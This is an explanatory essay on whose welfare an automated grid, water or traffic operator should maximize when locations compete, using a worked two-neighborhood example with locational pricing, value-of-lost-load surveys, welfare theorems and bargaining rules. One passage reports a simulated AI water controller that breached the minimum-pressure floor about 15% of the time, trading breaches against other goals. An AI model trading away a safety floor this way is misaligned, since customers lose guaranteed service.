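# Whose welfare an autonomous infrastructure operator should optimize when locations compete

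## What an infrastructure operator decides and why locations compete

An infrastructure operator is the person, organization or software that decides in real time how a shared network runs. On a power grid, the operator decides how much each plant produces. In a water system, it decides which pumps run and how far each valve opens. On the roads, it decides which approach to a junction gets the green light and for how long. Control-room staff used to make most of these decisions by hand or from fixed timetables. Software now does much of this work, and since 2025 at least one very large city has put AI agents in charge of traffic signals. These agents are programs that use AI models to work through a task without a person directing every step.

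Few residents need to care how the operator allocates capacity until there isn't enough for everyone. On a hot evening when a power line is full, or at rush hour, more for one neighborhood means less for another. By then, whoever configured the software has already decided how much each neighborhood's loss counts, whether or not they thought of it as an ethical decision.

Almost all of this software has an objective, the quantity that the controller makes as large or as small as possible, and constraints, limits that the controller may not break, such as the capacity of a line or a guaranteed minimum of service. The controller can trade away anything in its objective for a large enough gain elsewhere, so it might let water pressure on one street drop a little to save electricity. If the designer makes a minimum pressure a constraint instead, the controller may not go below it, however much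 electricity that would save.

### What the controllers decide, minute by minute

PJM, the company that runs the high-voltage grid across all or part of thirteen US states, matches supply to demand with a program called security-constrained economic dispatch. According to PJM's *SCED Overview*, the program uses the demand forecast and planned exchanges with neighboring grids to calculate a level in megawatts for every generator already running and for customers who can vary their consumption. A separate program selects which plants to switch on. The dispatch program minimizes total production cost or, in a market, maximizes total social welfare, roughly the value buyers place on the electricity minus the cost of making it. Its solution must stay within the physical limits of the plants and the lines. The calculation often repeats every five minutes, or every fifteen in some markets.

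The constraints start to matter when the network is congested, meaning that demand for a line, pipe or road exceeds what it can carry. PJM's *Transmission Congestion Can Increase Costs* (2024) defines congestion on a grid as a situation in which the cheapest electricity cannot flow freely to an area, so more expensive power has to supply it. Potomac Economics' *How Do Electricity Prices Reflect Transmission Congestion?* explains that once a line reaches its operating limit, the operator must run costlier plants in place of cheaper ones to avoid overloading it. If no plant on the far side of the bottleneck can make up the difference, the operator's last resort is load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running.

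A water operator works with pumps and valves. Wen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WaterAdmin*, write the objective as a weighted sum of two things to keep small:

γ₁ × (average gap between actual and target pressure) + γ₂ × (cost of energy)

Pressure at each point of demand must also stay between a minimum and a maximum, and the flow in each pipe within its limits. In their tests, Wen and colleagues set the target at 60 pounds per square inch (psi), the minimum at 20 and the maximum at 100. The two weights, γ₁ and γ₂, set how much pressure the operator will give up to save a dollar. Averaging matters just as much, because it makes a shortfall of 20 psi at one address count the same as a shortfall of 1 psi at each of twenty addresses. Squaring the gaps, as Wen and colleagues did in their tests, is also defensible engineering, but it makes one large shortfall count for more than many small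 ones with the same total.

Traffic signals divide green time among competing approaches to an intersection. The two most widely used adaptive systems, SCOOT and SCATS, together control more than 60,000 intersections. Their exact workings are trade secrets, but *FairSCOSCA* (Riehl, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs their common principles from the published literature. Detectors in the road measure how much of each green phase cars use. If an approach had 40 seconds of green and 10 went unused, its degree of saturation is 0.75. After every cycle, the controller gives extra green to the approach with the highest saturation, up to a cap, and takes it from the others. Every fifth cycle, it adjusts the cycle length to keep the busiest lane's saturation near 0.9, lengthening the cycle above 0.925 and shortening it below 0.875. It also staggers the start of green from one intersection to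 the next so that cars leaving the most crowded district get successive green lights.

### Why the far end of a network loses

Electricity for the last house on a feeder, the local line that runs out from a substation, travels the line's whole length. The cable's impedance, its opposition to alternating current, lowers the voltage along the way, so the far end reaches its voltage limit first. Most of the recent evidence concerns power flowing the other way, from household solar panels, which makes the voltage rise toward the end of the line. *Large-Scale Processing and Validation of Grid Data* (2025) explains that connection points close to the transformer can take more solar power because less impedance separates them from it. *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (de Carvalho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on such feeders and concludes that control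 aimed only at efficiency favors customers near the substation. Those farther out get a smaller allowance to connect panels and face more curtailment, meaning that the operator orders their panels to produce less than they could.

The physical network determines what it takes to serve each location, but which locations go short also depends on the operator's objective. *Fairness-aware Dynamic Hosting Capacity and the Impacts of Strategic Solar PV Curtailment* (2025) compares two objectives on a test feeder with 36 connection points, keeping the wires the same. The linear objective counts every kilowatt equally wherever it arises, while the logarithmic one gives less credit for each additional kilowatt at the same point. Two of the points had different hourly allowances under the two objectives.

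In a water network, the scarce resources are pressure and the energy needed to create it. *Optimal Scheduling of Water Distribution Systems* (2018) sets a minimum pressure for every tap and adds it to the height of the ground to get the level the pumps have to reach. But elevation alone is a poor predictor of the energy needed to supply a location, because the water's route also matters. *Marginal energy intensity of water supply* (2021) examined a network with 334 points of use and a single source. The water that took the most energy to deliver went to low-lying dead ends far from the pumps, on the other side of high ground. The pumps had to lift that water over the hill, and valves dissipated the excess pressure where it would have strained the pipes on the downhill side. Networks with several sources can show other patterns.

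Where water runs only part of the day, low-income neighborhoods often get lower pressure and shorter hours than rich ones, according to *Optimizing intermittent water supply in urban pipe distribution networks* (2015). This correlation between income and service could come from where poor neighborhoods are along the pipes, from which pipes the city chose to lay and repair, or from both.

In traffic control, the disadvantaged location is often the side street. A second of green on a busy main road lets more cars through than a second on a quiet side road, and every switch between them wastes a few seconds on yellow. Riehl and colleagues argue that controlling signals only for efficiency systematically penalizes side roads. They simulated five junctions in Esslingen, Germany, with a controller modeled on SCOOT and SCATS. The median delay was 138 seconds for drivers who started on a side road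 and 115 for those who started on the main road. Per kilometer traveled, the average delays were nearly equal (275 seconds against 267), but the worst delay on the side roads was almost double that on the main road. The saturation measure also works against extreme neglect, because an approach that already has plenty of green wastes more of it and so scores lower. Max-pressure control, an alternative that responds to queues, made drivers from both kinds of road wait longer, and those from the side roads waited longest. One simulated street is weak evidence about cities in general, but the longer median delay for side-road drivers is consistent with the difference in how many cars each second of green lets through.

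In all three networks, a controller that maximizes the total gain first serves the places that gain the most per unit of capacity. A place that needs more capacity for the same service comes last, unless the controller gives each unit of service there enough extra weight to offset the extra capacity.

### Two neighborhoods on one line

A small example makes the conflict exact. Hillside and Riverside have equal populations, and each wants 80 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity this evening. Each MWh for Hillside uses 1 unit of line capacity, each MWh for Riverside uses 1.5, and the line has 120 units. If *h* and *r* are the amounts the two neighborhoods receive, the operator can choose any pair, neither above 80, for which

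h + 1.5r ≤ 120

The factor of 1.5 is much larger than ordinary losses in a cable would justify, but it has a simple physical reading. Suppose one feeder runs from the substation to Hillside and then on to Riverside, and the second stretch has half the resistance of the first. Power for both neighborhoods, h + r, crosses the first stretch, and only r crosses the second. The voltage drop along each stretch is roughly its resistance times the power it carries, so by the time the line reaches Riverside the total drop is 1 × (h + r) + 0.5 × r, which is h + 1.5r. The 120 units are then the largest drop that the customers' equipment can tolerate. (This treats demand as steady through the evening and leaves out the energy lost as heat.)

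Meeting both requests in full would take 80 + 120 = 200 units, so someone goes short under any rule. Once the line is full, every 2 MWh sent to Riverside takes 3 MWh from Hillside, which is always a bad exchange for a controller that counts MWh. But a Riverside resident could point out that the two neighborhoods have the same number of people, ask for the same amount, and differ only in where the wire runs. Should the operator count the longer wire against Riverside, as a shop passes on delivery charges, or treat it as bad luck that Hillside ought to share?

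The example deliberately leaves out what the electricity is for, whether Riverside is poorer or has more residents who depend on medical equipment, and whether Hillside could pay Riverside to go without. Any of these could change the answer.

### How much the software decides alone in late 2026

"Autonomous" can refer to the current wave of AI or to much older forms of automation. For example, according to manual text from PJM (2016), its dispatch calculation already ran automatically every five minutes. That is conventional optimization software, with an objective and constraints that people wrote.

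The newer AI tools for US grids mostly advise operators, and none of the projects described here would have an AI system run a grid. The main public program is the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to apply AI to science and energy. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PNNL Powers Biotechnology, Grid Operations, Nuclear Science* (2026) describes a national platform meant to support grid operators in real time, which those operators will test for planning, forecasting and decision-making. Coad (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission's AI-Driven Research To Strengthen US Grid* that the work builds on an earlier language model for system operators and includes checks on whether the grid stays stable when a line or a generator fails. Brookhaven Lab leads a three-year, $14.2 million project on a model that should simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours, chiefly for planning how to add new loads.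 The 278 projects in the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) are research awards across many sciences, and were still subject to negotiation when the department announced them in July.

*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use AI mainly to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first. It also quotes an expert who thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system did and why. Some uses are closer to direct control. *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (Larson, 2026) reports that the two utilities saved $20 million through better dispatch and up to $100,000 an hour through forecasting, but the savings don't show whether a person approves each schedule. AI that only advises can also shift service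 between places. If a forecast underestimates Riverside's demand, Riverside may be undersupplied even when a human operator makes the final decision.

Traffic control has gone further, with SCOOT and SCATS changing signal timings without a person in the loop for decades. 卢 (2026), in *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵*, a story from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that AI agents in Shanghai now manage congestion at more than 1,200 intersections, on 15 major road sections and in five core districts, where average speeds have risen 4.1%, 14.3% and 12% respectively. Police officers who used to retime the lights by hand at jammed junctions have moved to other work. At one spot, the AI clears a jam by varying the lights upstream so that cars enter the next stretch in batches, which makes some drivers wait upstream. 卢 writes that AI "took over" the signals but doesn't say whether an officer approves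 any of the changes. The average speeds also don't show how long drivers on side streets wait.

Water has an equivalent, at least in simulation. Wen and colleagues argue against letting a language model work the pumps directly, since it may propose physically impossible settings, settle for poor solutions or respond too slowly. In their design, the language model reads event calendars, weather reports and staff instructions, and turns them into targets such as expected demand or a pressure range for a critical zone. A smaller trained model then sets the pumps and valves by itself. On a standard test network, with the language model supplying only demand forecasts, the best version used 0.85 MWh an hour, compared with 30 under the simulator's built-in rules, and its pressures stayed far closer to target on average. But pressure fell below the 20 psi floor about 15% of the time, compared with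 3% under the built-in rules, which kept the pressure too high almost everywhere. Training penalized the model for breaking the floor but didn't rule it out, so the model could trade breaches off against its other goals. Utilities may run comparable systems without publishing the details, so the simulation is a poor guide to how far the sector has gone.

There are four positions on what such an operator should do with Hillside and Riverside. Under a total-benefit rule, the operator sends each unit of capacity wherever it does the most good, regardless of who receives it. Under an equal-terms rule, it gives both neighborhoods the same service, or the same share of what they asked for, even if that reduces the total benefit. If it gives priority to the worst-off, it improves service for whichever neighborhood is faring worse before the other gains anything more. The fourth position is that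 a public body, such as a regulator or an elected council, should decide, because neither the software nor its engineers have the standing to do so.

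## The case for maximizing total benefit and pricing by location

Suppose a MWh is worth $1,000 to the residents of either neighborhood, and ignore the cost of generating it. If the operator gives both the same amount, each gets 48 MWh, the line is full, and the evening's electricity is worth $96,000. If the operator gives Hillside the 80 MWh it asked for and sends Riverside whatever the line can still carry, Riverside gets 26.7 MWh and the electricity is worth $106,700. The total-benefit rule therefore selects the second allocation.

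Economists who defend the rule object that an equal split gives up 10.7 MWh that nobody in either neighborhood gets to use. They don't usually think that Riverside deserves less, but they argue that letting Hillside have the extra power and paying Riverside for it wastes less and can leave both better off than an equal split. On this view, the operator should get as much as possible out of the line, and whoever sets taxes and benefits should decide how to share the proceeds. A tax office knows what households earn, which a grid operator generally doesn't, and it can help poor families wherever they live, whereas extra power for Riverside also goes to its rich households.

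The theoretical support comes from the second welfare theorem. It holds that, under idealized conditions, competitive markets can reach any efficient distribution if the government first makes the right lump-sum transfers, whose size people can't change by behaving differently. According to *Optimality and comparability*, a summary of a textbook chapter, the theorem would resolve the problems of economic policy if anyone could apply it, but such transfers are impractical. Real taxes depend on things people can change, such as how much they work, so these taxes cause some waste of their own. Leaving redistribution to the tax system is therefore a bet that taxes and benefits can help Riverside with a smaller loss than 10.7 MWh an evening, and that somebody will use them for that.

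### How the optimization produces a price for each place

The calculation that decides who gets power also yields a price for each location. *Spot Pricing of Electricity* (Schweppe, Caramanis and colleagues, 1988) brought the theory together in one book. Hogan's *Contract Networks for Electric Power Transmission* (1990) drew on it to propose a system of prices and long-term rights for the high-voltage grid. As in PJM's dispatch program, the operator maximizes the benefits to consumers minus the cost of generation, within the limits of the plants and lines. Hogan also writes out the circuit laws that determine how power divides among the lines.

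With one line and no generation cost, this reduces to:

maximize 1,000h + 1,000r

subject to h + 1.5r ≤ 120, with neither h nor r above 80

To maximize total benefit, the operator compares the benefit per unit of line capacity at each location. A unit yields $1,000 at Hillside and $667 at Riverside, where each MWh takes up 1.5 units. The operator therefore meets all of Hillside's demand first, which takes 80 units, and uses the other 40 to deliver 26.7 MWh to Riverside.

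Now imagine that the line had one more unit of capacity. Hillside already has everything it asked for, so the extra unit would carry two-thirds of a MWh to Riverside, worth $667. This is the line's shadow price, the amount by which the total would rise if the limit were one unit looser. A line with room to spare has a shadow price of zero. The price at each place follows directly:

price = cost of generation + shadow price × line capacity used per MWh

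Hillside's price is therefore $667 and Riverside's is $1,000. (Hogan adds a term for the energy lost in the wires.) At these prices, both neighborhoods are content with the amount of power the operator has chosen for them. Hillside pays $667 for power worth $1,000 to it, so it takes all 80 MWh. Riverside pays what the power is worth to it, so it has no reason to want more.

The operator collects $53,300 from Hillside and $26,700 from Riverside. Together these payments come to $80,000, which equals the value of the line's 120 units at $667 each and is three-quarters of the total benefit. Hillside's residents keep the remaining $26,700, while Riverside's residents receive a benefit equal to what they pay. Much of the argument about whether locational prices are fair is therefore about who gets the $80,000.

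On a grid with loops, it is harder to see how much scarce capacity each location uses, because electricity spreads over every available path. Hogan gives an example with two power plants and a city at the corners of a triangle. The three lines are identical, except that the one from the first plant to the city can carry only 600 megawatts (MW). Two-thirds of the first plant's power takes that line, and the rest flows past the second plant. Only a third of the second plant's power uses the limited line. The grid can therefore deliver 900 MW from the first plant or 1,800 MW from the second, and each MW from the first displaces two from the second. The example compares plants rather than neighborhoods, but the factor of two plays the same role as Riverside's 1.5.

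Savitski (2019), in *LMPs for (Technically-Inclined) Dummies*, works out the locational marginal prices (LMPs) on a similar triangle. The city needs 400 MW, one plant generates at $10 per MWh and the other at $20, and the line between the two plants can carry only 100 MW. If the cheap plant supplied the whole city, a third of its output, 133 MW, would flow over that line. The expensive plant's power flows along the line in the opposite direction, which frees up capacity. The cheapest workable solution is 350 MW from the cheap plant and 50 MW from the expensive one. To bring the city one more MW without overloading the line, the operator must take half from each plant, so the city's price is $15 per MWh.

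The limit on the line raises the cost of generation by $500 an hour, from $4,000 to $4,500. But it raises the city's bill by $2,000, from $4,000 to $6,000, because the higher price applies to every MWh. The $1,500 difference is congestion rent, the counterpart of the $80,000 above.

Most spot markets for electricity use prices of this kind, according to Potomac Economics, though usually for the high-voltage grid, not for separate neighborhoods on one feeder. Bohn, Caramanis and Schweppe (1984), in *Optimal Pricing in Electrical Networks over Space and Time*, found that the price difference between two locations changes with events across the network and sometimes reverses. Riverside, at the end of a single feeder, would become the cheaper location only when local solar panels or batteries send power back up the line.

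### Prices as a guide to investment

The operator could compute the best allocation, impose it, and bill both neighborhoods at the same rate. The argument for charging different prices by location is that people respond to them. At $1,000 per MWh, somebody may find it profitable to install a battery in Riverside or to run a factory there at night. The shadow price also shows the value of a bigger line. Raising the line's capacity from 120 units to 200 would give both neighborhoods all the power they want, and the extra power would be worth $53,300 on every evening like this one.

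Supporters made this case to the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission before it approved locational prices for PJM in 1997. As Savitski recounts, they argued that companies would build plants where prices were high and that large consumers would settle where prices were low. Opponents replied that locational pricing would overpay low-cost plants, base prices on generators' offers rather than their actual costs, and fail to bring prices down. They also complained that nobody would know the prices in advance and that the system was too complex.

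Savitski doesn't list fairness between regions as an objection, but it was one of the British government's reasons for rejecting regional wholesale prices in 2025. Octopus Energy, a supplier, still contests that decision. *Assessment of Locational Wholesale Pricing for GB* (2023), by the energy regulator Ofgem, had estimated the net benefit at up to £14 billion between 2025 and 2040, compared with doing nothing to improve locational signals.

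The investment argument is strongest for power plants and large consumers, which can choose where to build, and weaker for households. *When Do Consumers Lose from Variable Electricity Pricing?* (2025) points out that people on low incomes often can't respond fully to price signals even when they understand them, because they have fewer smart appliances and less flexible jobs. A high price in Riverside would therefore mostly just raise their bills.

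### Winners who could compensate losers

Moving from the equal split to the total-benefit allocation makes Riverside worse off, so an economist who refuses to weigh one person's gain against another's loss can't call it an improvement. The same problem arose when Britain repealed the Corn Laws, its tariffs on imported grain, in 1846. Repeal made food cheaper and landlords poorer. The encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* recounts Roy Harrod's 1938 argument that the community's gain exceeded the landlords' loss only if everyone counted as equal in some sense, an assumption Lionel Robbins thought unwarranted. Nicholas Kaldor answered in 1939 that nobody needed to make the comparison, because a change is an improvement if the winners could more than compensate the losers. John Hicks developed the idea, and economists now call it the Kaldor-Hicks test.

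In the example, Hillside gains 32 MWh, worth $32,000, and Riverside loses 21.3 MWh, worth $21,300. Hillside could compensate Riverside in full and still be $10,700 ahead, so the change passes the test. But it passes whether or not Hillside pays. If Hillside doesn't pay, Riverside is $21,300 worse off, and it isn't obvious why its residents should care that Hillside could have paid.

Hogan proposed building the payment into the market, though for companies that trade power and not for neighborhoods. Whoever holds a right to send a given amount of power between two points is entitled to the congestion charge between them on that full amount. A holder who can't send the power still gets the money, which covers the extra that congestion adds to the price of buying the same power at the destination.

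Suppose each neighborhood holds a right to 48 MWh, its share under the equal split. Riverside receives $48,000 for its right and Hillside receives $32,000, which together equal the $80,000 that the prices collect. Riverside then spends $26,700 on electricity and keeps $21,300 in cash, which equals its loss. Hillside pays a net $21,300 for 32 extra MWh that are worth $32,000 to it. With this division of rights, the total-benefit allocation leaves Hillside better off than the equal split and Riverside no worse off. Whether actual markets compensate the losing side depends on who holds the rights.

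### What an outage costs a customer

The $1,000 in the example is invented. For a real figure, planners use the value of lost load, an estimate of what it costs customers to go without a megawatt-hour of electricity. Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) produced one for ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid. The consultants asked almost 3,000 households to imagine particular outages and say whether they would pay a one-time fee for backup power. Depending on the answer, they might then ask about a higher or lower fee. Businesses estimated their own losses.

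On average, households would pay $7.03 to avoid an hour without power, which is $3,964 per MWh at a home's typical hourly use. The figure was $22,721 for medium and large businesses and $666,907 for small ones. Small businesses use so little electricity that even a moderate loss per outage produces a very high value per MWh. The average for the region, weighted by consumption, was $35,685, with a 95% confidence interval from about $25,000 to $53,000.

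ERCOT wanted the average for planning, such as judging how much reliability is worth paying for. If a controller used the separate figures to decide whom to cut off in a shortage, it would take up to 168 MWh from homes rather than one from small businesses, so a residential district would lose power long before a street of shops. Using the average for everyone avoids this, but *Resource Adequacy with Renewables and Storage* (2026) objects that a single reliability figure describes "a representative customer who does not exist". Even one household's value changes by the hour, since a home with a full battery needs the grid much less than the same home after days of little sun and wind.

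One alternative is priority service, in which customers choose from a menu of tariffs and pay less if they agree to lose power earlier. Customers willing to pay more must get service that is at least as reliable, or they would do better by pretending to value power less. Their choices then reveal how much they value power, so nobody has to survey them, but the operator still measures that value in money.

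The surveys have other weaknesses. NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain* estimated the value at £23,271 per MWh, close to an earlier study's 2011 estimate of £23,575 (in 2025 prices). Customers cared more about avoiding a power cut in winter than in summer, but they also use more electricity in winter, so the winter value per MWh came out lower. Comparing the two seasonal figures would wrongly suggest that customers mind winter power cuts less. Electricity North West's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long duration supply interruptions* (2025) adds that the method misses harms that appear only in long outages.

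One of Brattle's results is a particular problem for the total-benefit rule. Households where somebody's health depended on electricity would pay more than others to avoid a short outage, but about the same to avoid a longer one. It is hard to believe that a long outage is no worse for them than for other households. Perhaps they had reached the limit of what they could afford, or expected to go somewhere with power. We can't tell which from the averages alone.

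### When willingness to pay follows income

Brattle's review of earlier studies also concluded that the value of lost load probably depends on income, and that people may offer less because they have less money. Suppose that Hillside is poorer. Its residents need the electricity as much as before but would pay only $600 per MWh, while Riverside's would still pay $1,000.

A unit of line capacity now yields $600 in Hillside and $667 in Riverside. The operator therefore sends Riverside all 80 MWh it wants, which fills the line and leaves Hillside with nothing. Total electricity delivered drops from 106.7 MWh to 80, although nobody's needs have changed. The outcome is also very sensitive to the value of electricity in Hillside, which would get everything it asked for at $668 per MWh and nothing at $666. Hillside's blackout also passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. Compared with the equal split, Riverside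 gains $32,000 and Hillside loses $28,800, so Riverside could again compensate Hillside.

The trouble is that willingness to pay mixes two things together:

willingness to pay = welfare gained from a MWh ÷ welfare gained from a dollar

If a dollar matters more to poor households, they will offer fewer dollars for the same relief. *A Fair, Flexible, Zero-Waste Digital Electricity Market* (2025) argues that electricity is especially prone to this problem because essential uses and inability to pay are common. Maximizing surplus can then favor luxury use by high-income customers while others lose essential services, and the result still counts as an improvement in welfare. *When Do Consumers Lose from Variable Electricity Pricing?* measures welfare in money, but notes that inadequate heating or cooling can harm health in ways that willingness to pay doesn't reflect.

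The simplest reply from defenders of the total-benefit rule is to value a MWh equally for every household, as planners do when they use one average. At $1,000 per MWh in both neighborhoods, Hillside is back at 80 MWh and Riverside at 26.7. This removes the effect of income, but it also ignores differences in need, such as between a ventilator and a heated pool.

Another reply is to keep the measured values and correct them for income. Multiplying Hillside's $600 by 1.67 raises it to about $1,000 and restores the original allocation. That weight is right if incomes in Hillside are 60% of those in Riverside and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, a common assumption. Weights can also reflect vulnerability, which moves the rule closer to priority for the worst-off. But any such weight is a judgment about how much a dollar matters to different people, the kind of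 comparison Kaldor hoped to avoid.

Rebates change who has the money without changing the money values placed on electricity. Suppose Hillside owns the 48 of the line's 120 units that it uses under the equal split, and can sell them. At $640 a unit, it would receive about $30,700 for electricity that it values at $28,800. Riverside would also gain, because those units would bring it 32 MWh worth $32,000. An economist can fairly ask who benefits from forbidding a sale that both sides want. I think this is the best of the replies when each household can really choose whether to sell.

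Compensation works less well when the operator cuts power to a whole district within minutes and the credit arrives on next month's bill, because people who store insulin need refrigeration during the outage.

### Adding up welfare instead of money

Both the income weights and the equal values treat dollars as a stand-in for how well people's lives go. Harsanyi's (1955) *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* gave an influential argument for adding up welfare itself. His aggregation theorem, which Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) restate, assumes that each person ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility. That means giving every outcome a number and averaging the numbers, weighted by probability. A planner who judges on society's behalf does the same, and agrees whenever everyone prefers one prospect to another or everyone is indifferent between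 them. The planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

For example, suppose the residents of each neighborhood are indifferent between 40 MWh for certain and a coin toss between 80 and nothing. The operator could send 40 MWh to each neighborhood, or toss one coin to decide which gets 80 and which gets none. Every resident is indifferent between these plans, so the planner must be too. A planner who disliked unequal outcomes would prefer sending 40 to each, against the residents' unanimous view. An egalitarian can reply that each resident judged only their own prospects, and that the inequality is visible only when both neighborhoods are considered together. One of the main disagreements between supporters and critics of the total-benefit rule is whether that reply justifies overriding everyone.

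The theorem does not fix the weights, so a planner could count Hillside ten times as much as Riverside and still satisfy every assumption. The forum post *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* notes that equal weights follow easily from an added assumption that everyone counts equally. Harsanyi thought this assumption unnecessary, because a rational person judging impersonally would take the unweighted average of everybody's utility.

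Amartya Sen raised a deeper objection, that Harsanyi's theorems have little to do with social ethics. Utility in the theorems represents how someone ranks gambles, and the assumptions don't make it a measure of how well that person's life is going. It also has no natural unit. Doubling the utility numbers of all Hillside residents would change none of their choices, but it would double their influence on the sum unless the planner halved their weight. So an operator adding up welfare still has to decide how to compare one person's welfare with another's.

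If the operator makes that comparison, the total-benefit rule becomes less harsh, because the first few MWh keep lights and refrigerators running and the last few matter much less. Suppose each neighborhood's welfare rises with the square root of the electricity it gets. Total welfare is then highest when Hillside gets 72 MWh and Riverside gets 32. Compared with the original solution, the total delivered falls by 2.7 MWh and Riverside gets 5.3 MWh more. Riverside still gets less than half as much as Hillside, despite having the same number of people and the same needs, because its longer wire still counts against it when the operator maximizes total welfare.

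## The case for serving every location on equal terms

Supporters of equal terms think the length of Riverside's wire shouldn't count at all. Riverside's residents didn't choose where the utility put the substation. If the utility had built it at the other end of the line, the total-benefit rule would have left Hillside short instead, although neither neighborhood's people or needs would be different.

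Defenders of the total-benefit rule can reply that people choose where to live, and that homes with a weak electricity supply ought to be cheaper. That is reasonable for a company looking for a factory site, but less so for a tenant, since rental listings don't include information about the quality of the supply.

Another argument is that customers in both neighborhoods are entitled to equal terms because they pay for the network through their bills and can't switch to a rival line. European law requires grid operators to give non-discriminatory access, as Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026) point out in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*. Concern for fairness between regions also helped to preserve Britain's single national wholesale price. According to *Large-Scale Processing and Validation of Grid Data*, every household should ideally be able to connect the solar panels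 it wants, wherever it is and whatever its neighbors have installed. But non-discrimination doesn't settle how much each place should get, because an operator that sends every unit of line capacity to its most valuable use also applies one rule to everybody.

Rhodes and Mathieu (2026), in *Economic Fairness of Operating Envelopes for Distributed Energy Resource Aggregations*, simulated a network with 55 connection points besides the substation. The six nearest the substation had roughly ten times the load and solar capacity of the rest. When they maximized the total solar power that the network could accept, most of the points farther away got a limit of zero. Equal limits let every point supply some power, but the total was smaller. They also simulated maximizing the total and dividing its value equally among the points. This credited each point with about twice as much as equal limits did,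 even if its own panels had to stay off.

Solar panel owners seem to have little to complain about under this arrangement, but when it is applied to air conditioning, customers at the end of the line are paid and left with hot houses. Rhodes and Mathieu warn that the payment may be worth less to these customers than the cooling they lose. One option they suggest is to set unequal limits on generation but equal limits on consumption. Hillside and Riverside are competing for electricity to use, so this argument supports giving them equal service rather than equal money.

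### What an operator can know about two households

The total-benefit rule also requires the operator to know how much good a kilowatt does in one home compared with another, and it may not have that information. Economists call such judgments interpersonal comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparisons of levels (is Riverside worse off than Hillside?) from comparisons of units (would Riverside gain more from an extra MWh than Hillside would lose?). Someone can accept one kind and reject the other. For example, a nurse may be sure which of two patients is in more pain without knowing whether a dose would relieve one of them twice as much as the other.

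Kenneth Arrow rejected both kinds. As *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) recounts, he wrote in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", and Harsanyi argued the opposite four years later. The disagreement matters to engineers because of a group of theorems from the 1970s and 1980s, which Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025) adapted to automatic control in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*. Suppose a planner has to rank allocations, whatever the individual benefits turn out to be, and accepts three conditions:

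- **Pareto:** if everybody is better off under one allocation than under another, the planner ranks it higher.
- **Independence:** the ranking of two allocations depends only on how people fare under those two, and not on what else was possible.
- **Continuity:** very small changes in people's benefits don't overturn a clear preference.

The planner can then express the ranking as a single formula that depends only on the individual benefits. This is the welfarism theorem. Kevin Roberts published a version in 1980, but its continuity condition was slightly too weak. Hammond (2021), in *Roberts’ weak welfarism theorem*, constructed a two-person counterexample in which the welfare formula jumps at one point, and repaired the theorem with a stronger condition. Shilov and colleagues show that this stronger condition holds for all the kinds of comparability engineers would normally assume.

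The theorem leaves the formula open, but the planner can narrow it down by deciding which comparisons of benefit to allow. If nobody can compare Hillside's scale of benefit with Riverside's, rescaling one neighborhood's numbers shouldn't change the decision. Rescaling can change which allocation has the largest sum, so a planner can use sums only if it can compare units of benefit across neighborhoods. The table applies the same reasoning to the other cases, with MWh as the measure of benefit and both neighborhoods counting equally.

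| What the operator can compare | Formula that remains | Hillside and Riverside (MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Levels only | The benefit of whoever is worst off | 48 and 48 |
| Units only | The sum of benefits | 80 and 26.7 |
| Levels and units | The average benefit, adjusted for inequality | Either of the above, depending on the size of the adjustment |
| Neither | The product of gains over a fixed benchmark | 60 and 40 |

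The levels-only result needs one more condition, that a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one never makes things worse as long as it doesn't reverse their positions. Without any comparisons of welfare between neighborhoods, the only formulas that satisfy all three conditions follow one neighborhood's interests and ignore the other's. To avoid this, the planner has to relax independence, as the last row does, and let the ranking depend on a benchmark, such as no service at all.

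So the operator's ignorance is a good argument against the sum, but a weaker one for equal megawatt-hours. The first row supports 48 and 48 only if the operator can tell that a neighborhood with 40 MWh is worse off than one with 60. If the operator can't tell, the table supports 60 and 40.

Some economists think they can construct the missing comparisons. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) develops a way to compare differences in utility between people, and proves that a planner who uses only those differences and otherwise accepts Arrow's conditions must maximize the sum of utilities. If an operator could measure those differences, the argument from ignorance would become an argument for the total-benefit rule.

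A more modest approach is to compare services instead of feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that measures based on resources may be easier to compare between people, and any utility can measure the electricity it delivers. But an operator can add up megawatt-hours as easily as it can equalize them, so choosing them as the measure doesn't decide between the two rules.

### Two rules borrowed from bargaining

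If the operator does not compare the two neighborhoods' benefits, it can treat the neighborhoods as negotiators. Bargaining theory studies how parties might divide the gains from an agreement, given what each would get if the talks failed. Its two best-known rules are the Nash solution and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

Nash's rule maximizes the product of the gains. With no service as the fallback, the operator has to

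maximize h × r, subject to h + 1.5r ≤ 120

The solution gives each neighborhood half of the line, 60 units, which carries 60 MWh to Hillside and 40 to Riverside. Riverside still gets less because its wire is longer, but the rule can never cut it off, since the product would then be zero. Switching to the total-benefit allocation would raise Hillside's supply by a third and cut Riverside's by a third. In general, no feasible change from this solution produces percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses, a property called proportional fairness.

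Changing the units in which gains are measured doesn't change this rule's result. Shilov and colleagues use the rule to divide irrigation water among farmers whose crops and soils differ too much for a regulator to compare. Each farmer's gain is the water received times an unknown yield. The yields only multiply the product of the gains by a constant, so they don't affect how the water is divided. If the regulator raises each gain to the power of the farmer's water rights, each farmer gets water in proportion to those rights, which is how many places already divide irrigation water.

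The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule compares what each party gets with the most it could have had. It moves everybody the same fraction of the way from a fallback to that best case, and makes the fraction as large as the network allows:

(amount received − fallback) ÷ (best case − fallback) = the same for everyone

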